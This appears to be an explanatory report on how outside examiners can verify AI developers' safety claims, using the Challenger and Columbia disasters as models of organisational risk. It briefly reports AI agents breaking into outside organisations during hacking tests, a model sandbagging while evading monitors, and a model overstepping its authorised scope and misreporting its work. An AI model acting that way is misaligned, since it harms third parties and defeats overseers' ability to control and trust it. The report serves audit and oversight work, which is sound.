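# How outsiders can examine AI developers' safety claims and the organisations behind them

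## What AI developers claim about safety and who checks it

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems that are among the most capable in existence. In late 2026, these companies include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their main products are large models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data. These models can answer questions, write software and, when they run as "agents", use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and an agent may take steps towards its goal that nobody wanted. Developers therefore make safety claims, which are statements that a risk is low, that a safeguard works or that staff followed a procedure.

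Customers, governments and the public act on AI developers' safety claims and mostly have to take them on trust. Outside examiners try to replace some of that trust with evidence, using methods from financial auditing, accident investigation, journalism and social science.

### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim about a model is usually a claim that it cannot do something dangerous. Anthropic (2026), in its web summary of its model documentation, concludes that Claude Opus 5.5 does not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In Anthropic's evaluations, the model performed much like the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1. Experts who probed it found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the literature because it had relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic infers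 that the model cannot stand in for scarce specialists. This conclusion covers only novel weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic treats the same model as able to give significant help to a person with a basic technical background, and it relies on safeguards instead.

Developers tend to support claims about a safeguard with a number. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) reports that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" evaluations, which use prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The improvement is large, but OpenAI chose the requests, and readers can conclude little from the percentage without knowing how hard they were. The post also makes a bolder claim about an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a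 test of their hacking ability. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

Claims about procedure describe what people did and in what order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says OpenAI requires a safety review (a release gate) before a model advances to the next stage. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra had already described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", where alignment means the degree to which a model behaves as its makers intend. The November post says only that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, so the group may never see some of them. There is some evidence that the gates can stop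 a release. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems told reporters, the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

Claims about the organisation concern who can block whose decisions. When OpenAI restructured its business in 2025, the Attorney General of Delaware, Kathy Jennings, made her consent depend on a set of commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's members are board members, not safety staff. The staff body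 is the Safety Advisory Group. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in April 2025, as AI News summarised them, this group can recommend a delay, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A claim that "safety people" can stop a launch at OpenAI therefore needs to specify which body it means.

### The documents that carry the claims

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company sets capability thresholds for each danger. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many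 well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level.

Most claims about models and safeguards are in system cards, which developers publish with the model to report tests and safeguards. Developers can revise a card after release, so a figure taken from one needs a date. For example, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the Astra card's change log on 22 September that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and put the new results in an appendix.

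A risk report is broader, because in it the developer argues how much risk its systems together pose. Anthropic's report from the period of Claude Opus 4.6 includes an overall risk assessment, a weighing of risks against benefits, and a review of earlier deployment decisions. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk (the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing incidents that came to light during cybersecurity tests.

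A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, but frontier AI developers are only beginning to. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that in September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as in those two industries. By November, OpenAI listed them among its new processes.

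Developers' claims about their own organisation often appear in none of these documents. For example, the power of OpenAI's board committee to halt releases is on record because a state official negotiated over it.

### What testing a model cannot reach

An outsider with enough access to a model can test claims about the model and its safeguards by writing new requests and recording the responses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from such results much beyond the settings of the test. A low score on a dangerous task is also reassuring only if the testers tried hard and the model did not underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when researchers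 pushed it to evade its monitors.

Testing a model cannot verify claims about a developer's procedures and organisation. The model's outputs would be the same whether the safety review took a month or an afternoon, whether the reviewers saw all the results or a selection, and whether or not an executive overruled them. For example, under a rule that OpenAI announced in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who "are expected to pause the activity" if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Evidence of whether they did so would be in alert logs, timestamps and the memories of whoever was on call.

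Powers that exist on paper are even harder to assess. A board committee that has never halted a release may have had no reason to, may not have received the information that would have given it one, or may have decided that a dispute with management was not worth it. To tell which, an examiner needs minutes, interviews and, ideally, a case in which the committee and management disagreed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring promises, discussed in its September review what the company should disclose so that the public and the attorneys general can judge whether it is keeping those promises.

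These claims matter because much of the danger lies outside the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and that harm can occur even if a company never releases the model. They use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole from one component tested in isolation. The Hugging Face intrusion fits their description because it happened during the developer's own testing, where the public product's safeguards did not apply.

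### Verification, evaluation and audit

People in the field use "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the differences between them have practical consequences. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is broader and needs no prior claim. It covers any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For frontier AI audits, Brundage and colleagues also require the auditor to be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information.

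Someone who obtains the test records behind OpenAI's 91.5% figure and recounts the refusals is verifying the figure. Writing a new set of jailbreaks and measuring how often Astra refuses them is an evaluation of the safeguard, and it may produce a very different percentage without showing that OpenAI's was false. An auditor would probably do some of both, and would also examine how OpenAI chose its test set, who saw the results before release and whether the company followed its framework. By this definition, even good research that probes a public chatbot from outside is not an audit.

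### The examiners

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic cites METR's testing as evidence that Opus 5.5 cannot replace the company's researchers. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry body. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that works on standards for audits. Its founder, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, told Kahn (2026) that it has no interest in conducting audits itself (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

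Governments have their own institutes. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. Academics build many of the tests and study whether they measure what they should, sometimes in partnership with the companies. For example, researchers at Berkeley developed ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark in use during the Hugging Face intrusion, with collaborators who included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

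Journalists can reach people and documents that a company has not offered. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Regulators and attorneys general have legal leverage. Jennings spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to help. Courts can order a company to produce documents and can hear its executives under oath.

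### Evidence in the developer's hands

All of these examiners face a developer that holds most of the evidence, gains from a favourable reading of it and often decides who may see it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that the companies are racing each other, that there is no settled science for building these systems safely, and that all of them are improvising. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest, in which safety teams face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They add that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses non-public information.

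The evaluators' own disclosures support this. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to examine Astra over five business days before its release, reduced its plans to fit, and then received only four. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows in its reports, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator can refuse such terms but then gets no access, and NPR found no law that requires developers to give anyone access.

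Developers sometimes publish unfavourable findings about their own systems. Anthropic raised its own risk estimate, and OpenAI volunteered that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Statements against a company's interest are more credible than flattering ones, but outsiders still cannot tell what else the company knows and has left out.

Developers also have good reasons to keep some things secret. One is to prevent misuse. While testing Astra, OpenAI saw it discover and exploit two previously unknown flaws in widely used browser software, and publishing the details before the maintainers could fix them would have helped attackers. Companies withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats for the same reason, and a full description of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. Another reason is to prevent theft, since a precise account of how a company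 protects its models would help anyone planning to steal one. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, because competitors would most like to know their training methods and how they allocate computing power.

Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this material should stay confidential. But they point out that companies already show sensitive information, under strict terms, to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems, and could do the same for safety. For instance, a few members of an audit team might read certain records on the company's premises and publish only their conclusions. That seems right as far as it goes, because the three reasons are strong arguments against publication but much weaker ones against an examiner who is bound to secrecy. They still have some force there, since each additional reader is another way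 for a secret to get out. The public also can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides instructions for making a weapon or something that would embarrass the company.

### How outside scrutiny became a public promise

At the start of 2026 these were questions for specialists. AVERI opened on 15 January with a proposal for audits, and Brundage told Kahn that the companies "kind of write their own rules". In July, the Hugging Face intrusion occurred and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), this was the company's first such pause for safety reasons. OpenAI also said it intended to involve external organisations.

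In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which insists that such evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. On 29 September, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four outside assessors, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of what Altman had promised.

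## How organisations produce risk

An organisational source of risk is a feature of a company's incentives, structure, culture or decision process that makes harm more likely. Much of what researchers know about these features comes from accidents in other industries, because a disaster can give them access to internal records that they rarely get otherwise. The best-documented case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) gathered the internal records and published its findings that June. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same records for a decade and reached a different explanation, which she published in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she reached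 it.

Together, the two accounts cover most of what an examiner looks for: production pressure, normalisation of deviance, structural secrecy, diffuse responsibility, groupthink, and safety staff without authority or resources. Nobody can observe these mechanisms directly, but each leaves traces in records and people's memories.

### Production pressure

Production pressure is the push to meet a schedule, budget or market date when safety work would get in the way. It can affect decisions without anyone ordering staff to cut corners. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle programme, and the agency's leaders tried to secure further funding by flying more often. A manager on the booster rocket project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the rocket's damaged seals. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive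 hardware, but the seals "didn't have serious economic consequences".

Pressure leaves traces in calendars, overtime records and budgets. An examiner can compare the time a plan allowed for a test with the time the testers got, and can check which open problems received staff and money. Pressure alone doesn't explain why NASA launched Challenger, though. NASA had already delayed that launch three times and the previous one seven times, and the engineers who objected to launching Challenger had earlier obtained a two-month delay. The agency could stop for a problem it considered serious, so the question is why it didn't consider this one serious.

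### How seal damage became normal

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings at each joint, a primary and a backup, kept the burning gas inside. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the metal parts of a joint bent apart under load, although the designers had expected them to press together, so the backup ring could lose contact just when it was needed. Marshall reclassified the joint in December 1982 as having no dependable backup. The following March, an official at NASA headquarters waived the rule that required one, less than a week before the next launch.

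Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Commission traced what happened when it did, both in the "field joints" between segments and in the joint at the rocket's nozzle.

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Calculated a worst case of 0.090 inches, noted that a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory, and kept flying |
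| January 1985 | Soot past primary rings in two field joints, and heat damage to a secondary ring for the first time | Judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its secondary ring had eroded too | Imposed a formal "launch constraint" in July, then waived it for every later flight |
| October 1985 | More soot and erosion | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |

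Normalisation of deviance is Vaughan's term for gradually accepting warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. At NASA it happened through engineering analysis. Engineers treated new damage as a possible danger, studied it and set a limit within which they thought it safe to fly. A successful flight then became a precedent for the next decision. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that the engineers would work out what had gone wrong and fix it, and the shuttle's repeated safe return made the fixes look successful.

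The limits were weaker than they looked. The margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inches is about 5%. When the April 1985 damage went far beyond the calculated maximum, engineers blamed a leak test that had failed to detect a bad seal in the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project's manager, that if the calculation was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too. NASA's remedy was to run the leak test at higher pressure, although engineers knew that this could blow holes in the protective putty and direct jets of gas at the rings. As NASA raised the nozzle test pressure in two steps, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

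An examiner looking for this mechanism would compare successive versions of a limit with the measurements that came just before each change. Repeated waivers and problems that staff close without fixing are other signs. In December 1985 a Thiokol manager, Brian Russell, asked for formal closure of the O-ring problem while his colleagues were still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy later called that listing an error.

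### What senior managers did not hear

NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, starting with the contractor and ending at headquarters. In February 1985 Thiokol and Marshall prepared an 18-page analysis of the January damage, including a warning that cold made gas more likely to get past an O-ring. By the time the analysis reached headquarters, it was a one-page chart with no mention of temperature. Vaughan found that this was typical. Day-long arguments over thick packets of charts were condensed to two pages and ten minutes at the top review, and the contradictory data was lost.

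She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the division of work and the chain of command keep people from seeing how serious a problem is, even when no individual is hiding it. The Presidential Commission found that officials at the two most senior levels did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers. Distance between units made this worse. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), Marshall sent only one copy of its monthly list of open problems to the Houston centre that managed the shuttle programme, and that copy went to an engineer in an unrelated division.

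To find structural secrecy, an examiner needs every version of the same finding, from the test team's notes to the slide that executives saw. The examiner also needs to check what the executives did know. In August 1985, NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on the whole history of seal damage. The briefing recommended continuing to fly, but the Challenger Commission judged that it contained enough to require a fix before the next flight.

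### The eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The joints had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest previous launch, in January 1985. That evening the engineers joined a teleconference with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, who had worked on the seals for years, explained that cold rubber is harder and slower to fill a gap. In Thiokol's bench tests, a rubber ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal moving away from it, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had still not recovered when the testers stopped after ten minutes. In flight, the seal had to form within a fraction of a second.

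NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against launching. Thompson used a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly used photographs of the soot, and each stopped when he realised he was not getting through. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other executives made the decision without polling the engineers,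 and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend a launch.

Lund told the Commission that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready to fly. That night he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. This kind of reversal in the burden of proof is easy to miss at the time, but an examiner can often see it afterwards by asking who had to produce evidence and what would have happened if nobody had any.

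Responsibility for the decision was diffuse, because everyone could point to someone else. Hardy deferred to the contractor, whose executives were reacting to Marshall's objections. Boisjoly thought management had the right to decide once he had spoken. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, chose not to take the dispute to the next level, although his deputy thought the programme manager in Houston should know. The officials with final authority approved the launch without hearing that any engineer had objected. In records, diffuse responsibility looks like a long list of approvals in which no one gives their own reason, or an objection that no one answered in writing.

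The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word "groupthink" in 1972 for the way members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. It fits the silence of the other engineers in the Utah room, but little else about the teleconference, which had 34 participants in three places, followed formal procedures and included heated argument. Vaughan attributes the outcome to assumptions that the participants shared about cost, hierarchy and what counts as engineering evidence. Minutes without dissent and objections that people raised in private but dropped in the meeting may be signs of groupthink, but a bad decision that everyone accepted does not prove it.

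The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference before the Challenger launch, and noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned them. At Marshall Space Flight Center, quality assurance staff answered to the official who developed the hardware they were checking. An organisation chart can reveal this kind of weakness, but outsiders can learn more about the authority safety staff have in practice from meeting invitations, budgets and what happened to past objections. After the accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator.

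### Damage and launch temperature

During the teleconference, someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to rule out cold as the explanation. The participants were comparing only the flights with damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on 3 of 20 flights at joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. The joint temperature for Challenger's launch was 31°F (−1°C). The Los Angeles Times (1986), reporting the Commission's findings, gave a similar count by air temperature, with damage on 4 of 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every colder launch.

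The 3-in-20 figure matches the Commission's flight-by-flight list only if one counts field joints alone, the type that failed on Challenger. Including nozzle joints raises it to 10 in 20. The higher leak-test pressure could also explain the damage on the four cold flights, since all of them came after NASA raised it for the field joints. But among the 15 flights after that change, field joints were damaged on all four cold flights and on only 2 of the 11 warmer ones, so temperature still seems to matter.

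The Commission concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F, which is a strong conclusion to draw from four flights. All four shuttles returned safely despite the damage, so no one could have predicted from the data that Challenger would be lost. The data were still a good reason to delay the launch, and anyone in the teleconference could have assembled them. An examiner who reviews a developer's incidents without asking for the uneventful tests can make the same mistake.

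### Why Vaughan rejected the story of rule-breaking

The common explanation for the Challenger disaster in 1986 was that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules. Vaughan believed this too, and wanted to use the disaster as an example in a book on organisational misconduct. She picked the three most controversial alleged violations to study closely. In the thirteenth month of her research, she found that all three actions had followed NASA's rules.

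The waived launch constraints are a good example. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document granting an exception after an extra review, but members of the Commission took "waive" to mean "ignore". By Vaughan's reading, a constraint guaranteed the review but did not necessarily stop the flight. Vaughan also found a 1981 NASA document that explained "acceptable risk" as the standard label for whatever risk remained after engineers had done what they could. The phrase had looked damning on the booster charts, but she found it on charts for other shuttle parts too.

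She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards in chronological order, comparing what people later told investigators with what they had signed at the time. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and 160 interview transcripts, and nearly 60% of the interviewees had never testified in public. She obtained the risk assessments for all the launches through the Freedom of Information Act. She waited until 1992 to interview the five key NASA managers, by which time she knew enough to ask them things that the Commission had not.

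Vaughan thinks the Commission went wrong because it had only three months, searched the documents by keyword and already knew the outcome. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called the seven who had opposed the launch to testify and none of those who had favoured it. She concludes that the disaster came from conformity, with people making a mistake by following their organisation's rules and habits.

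The records do not support Vaughan on every point. She accuses the Commission of misreporting a 1977 memo by the Marshall engineer Leon Ray, who wrote that "no change" to the joint design was unacceptable, not that the design itself was. But the Commission quotes the phrase correctly in its chapter on the joint's history, and it also found that Ray had drafted a 1979 memo calling Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". Vaughan's statement that no rules were broken is also too strong. Under a 1980 Marshall definition, a launch constraint lasted until someone fixed the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the flight, and ring damage kept occurring. NASA's procedures also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level, where managers apparently never heard of the one for ring damage. Her main point still holds up well, because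 most of the decisions that led to the accident went through the proper process.

Before publication, Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' agreement is weak confirmation, since her account cleared many of them of misconduct. The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related criticism in 1999, arguing that she had attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. An examiner who looked only for broken rules would miss most of what went wrong at NASA. Learning how insiders see things helps, but an examiner who sees everything their way may stop asking who overruled whom.

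### Columbia

Vaughan ended her 1996 book by warning that NASA was again under the economic strain that had preceded Challenger. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

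The board found a history much like that of the O-rings. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, but foam had come off on most flights and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance matter. A few months earlier, a piece from the same part of the tank had hit a booster, and flights continued. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986. It also described pressure to complete a stage of the space station by a fixed date in February 2004, and safety staff whose funding depended on the programmes they oversaw. The reorganisation after Challenger had not given these staff lasting independence.

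The Columbia accident is good evidence that replacing individuals does not remove an organisational cause, since most of the people involved were different from those involved in Challenger. However, it is not a fully independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she worked with the Columbia investigation board and helped it draw the parallel between the two accidents.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

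Researchers disagree about whether good organisation can prevent accidents of this kind. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have both interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways operators can't foresee, and tight coupling, meaning that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Extra safety devices may increase the risk by adding interactions.

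Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested this idea on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls behind an apparently excellent record. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and crews ran to nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had begun.

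Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious failures. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company with a nuclear plant. They found leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, close attention to small errors, and a habit of letting whoever knew most about the problem decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. If high-reliability research is right, organisations with these features will have far fewer serious accidents than comparable ones without them.

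It would count against normal accident theory if complex, tightly coupled organisations ran for a long time without serious accidents and their close calls also became rarer. A serious accident in an organisation that clearly had the high-reliability features beforehand would weaken the Berkeley view, especially if the overlapping checks had helped cause it. Both sides can explain such evidence away. Supporters of Perrow can attribute any quiet period to luck, because his theory gives no accident rate, and supporters of high reliability can decide after an accident that the organisation was never really reliable. La Porte has also replied to Sagan that his group never claimed accidents could be eliminated, so the two positions are less opposed than they first appear.

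Challenger is not strong evidence for either Perrow's theory or the Berkeley research. Perrow did not count it as a normal accident, because engineers had understood the weak part and warned about it. The dispute mostly affects what an examiner checks. An examiner who follows Perrow would check whether anyone can stop a process in time, and OpenAI's rule giving staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm assumes that they can. One who follows the Berkeley research would check what people do after a small failure, and whether a junior employee can halt work without being penalised later.

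### Where the comparison with AI fails

NASA's engineers could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch. AI developers have no comparable measure of how close a model is to causing serious harm, and some of their thresholds rest on judgement, so a safety margin can shrink without showing up in any measurement. AI models are also harder to test than O-rings because attackers look for ways around a model's safeguards and a model may behave differently when it is under test.

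An uneventful AI release is even weaker evidence of safety than an uneventful shuttle flight was. Everyone knew within days whether a shuttle launch had succeeded, but harm from an AI model may come months after release, far from the developer and through someone else's actions. It may also occur during testing, with no release at all.

Nuclear power is a poor match for other reasons. American plants need a licence, government inspectors work on site, and operators have decades of experience with designs that change slowly. Frontier developers in the United States need no comparable licence, and their technology changes within months. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, though they expect governance and safety culture to change more slowly. Aircraft carrier crews developed high-reliability practices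 through years of repetition, and AI developers may find such practices hard to build while their technology changes so quickly.

NASA was a public agency that required signatures at every level, and its files went to the National Archives. A private developer may settle the same question in a chat thread that nobody keeps, so a missing record could mean secrecy, haste or just informal habits. Commercial competition also creates a different pressure from an annual budget, because a rival can release first.

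### Traces at a frontier developer

These differences make the mechanisms harder to detect at a frontier developer, and none of the observations below is proof by itself. For instance, SecureBio lost one of its five promised days with GPT-6 Astra, which could be due to production pressure or an ordinary scheduling problem. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a commitment to pause, can also be interpreted in different ways. A pattern over several releases is more informative, particularly if the exceptions always favour going ahead. Staff surveys can help reveal the parts of a culture that aren't documented. The last column of the table lists the evidence most likely to distinguish a worrying explanation from an innocent one.

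| Mechanism | Possible observation | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Test periods get shorter while launch dates stay fixed | Automation made the tests faster | Planned and actual hours, and the list of tests dropped |
| Normalisation of deviance | Staff waive the same test for release after release | The test no longer measures anything useful | The reason written at the first waiver, and whether a better test replaced it |
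| Normalisation of deviance | The company rewrites a threshold when a model has nearly reached it | Better knowledge showed that the old threshold was badly placed | Drafts and their dates, compared with the dates of test results |
| Structural secrecy | A tester's warning is missing from the summary that executives read | Further testing resolved it | Every version of the summary, and the follow-up test |
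| Groupthink | Review minutes contain no disagreement | Staff settled their differences before the meeting | Earlier comments, and separate interviews with those present |
| Diffuse responsibility | Many people approve a release and nobody can explain the decision | Each person approved a separate specialist part | A named decision-maker, and written answers to objections |
| Safety staff without authority | A safety body never uses its veto | Teams fix problems before the veto is needed | Cases of disagreement, and launches that changed because of the body's advice |

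## Turning a safety claim into questions that evidence can answer

An examiner who looks for a worrying explanation, or an innocent one, will usually find some support for it, so it helps to decide beforehand what each finding would show. To do that, the examiner breaks the developer's claim into smaller statements that a record, a test or an interview could contradict.

Suppose a developer writes, "Every model passed the release gate before internal use." This invented claim resembles OpenAI's statement that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment.

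### The exact words

The examiner begins by copying the claim word for word, with its date and source, because a paraphrase tends to lose the words that matter. Several phrases in the example are open to interpretation. "Every model" could mean each model with a product name, or it could include versions saved partway through training, versions tuned for one customer and models that only staff use. "Passed" could mean that the model met the conditions or that someone granted an exception. "Internal use" might begin when the training team first runs the model or when the company opens it to all staff. Before requesting any records, the examiner should ask the developer which meanings it intended and write down the answers, so that the developer can't later pick whichever meanings fit the records.

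According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it has an internal model, called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and has not been through the full set of pre-deployment tests. Model 2 would have skipped a gate that required the full set for every model, but it may have passed one that required less of models that never leave the company.

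The date of a safety claim matters because developers change their definitions. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help to such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. A claim that a model is "below the threshold" therefore meant something different in February than it did in August.

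The same care applies to numbers. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, it said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. Without the answers, outsiders can't tell whether three is the total or only the number in the runs Anthropic reviewed.

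### What must be true

Next, the examiner lists what must be true for the claim to hold, and marks each premise as technical, procedural or organisational. Technical premises need tests and measurements, procedural ones need records and timestamps, and organisational ones mostly need interviews and an account of past disagreements. The examiner then names the evidence that would support each premise and the evidence that would refute it.

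| Premise | Kind | Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company knows which models were in internal use | Procedural | Its list matches the access logs and computing records | The logs show a model that is not on the list |
| The gate's conditions were fixed before the results came in | Procedural | A dated version of the conditions is older than the tests | Someone loosened a condition after seeing a result |
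| The tests could detect the danger, in the version that staff went on to use | Technical | Testers catch a fault planted on purpose, and the version numbers match | Staff used a later version that nobody tested |
| The model met the conditions | Technical | The examiner rescores the raw results and they fall within the limits | A raw result falls outside a limit |
| The decision came before the first use | Procedural | The sign-off is earlier than the first ordinary use in the access log | Staff were using the model before the sign-off |
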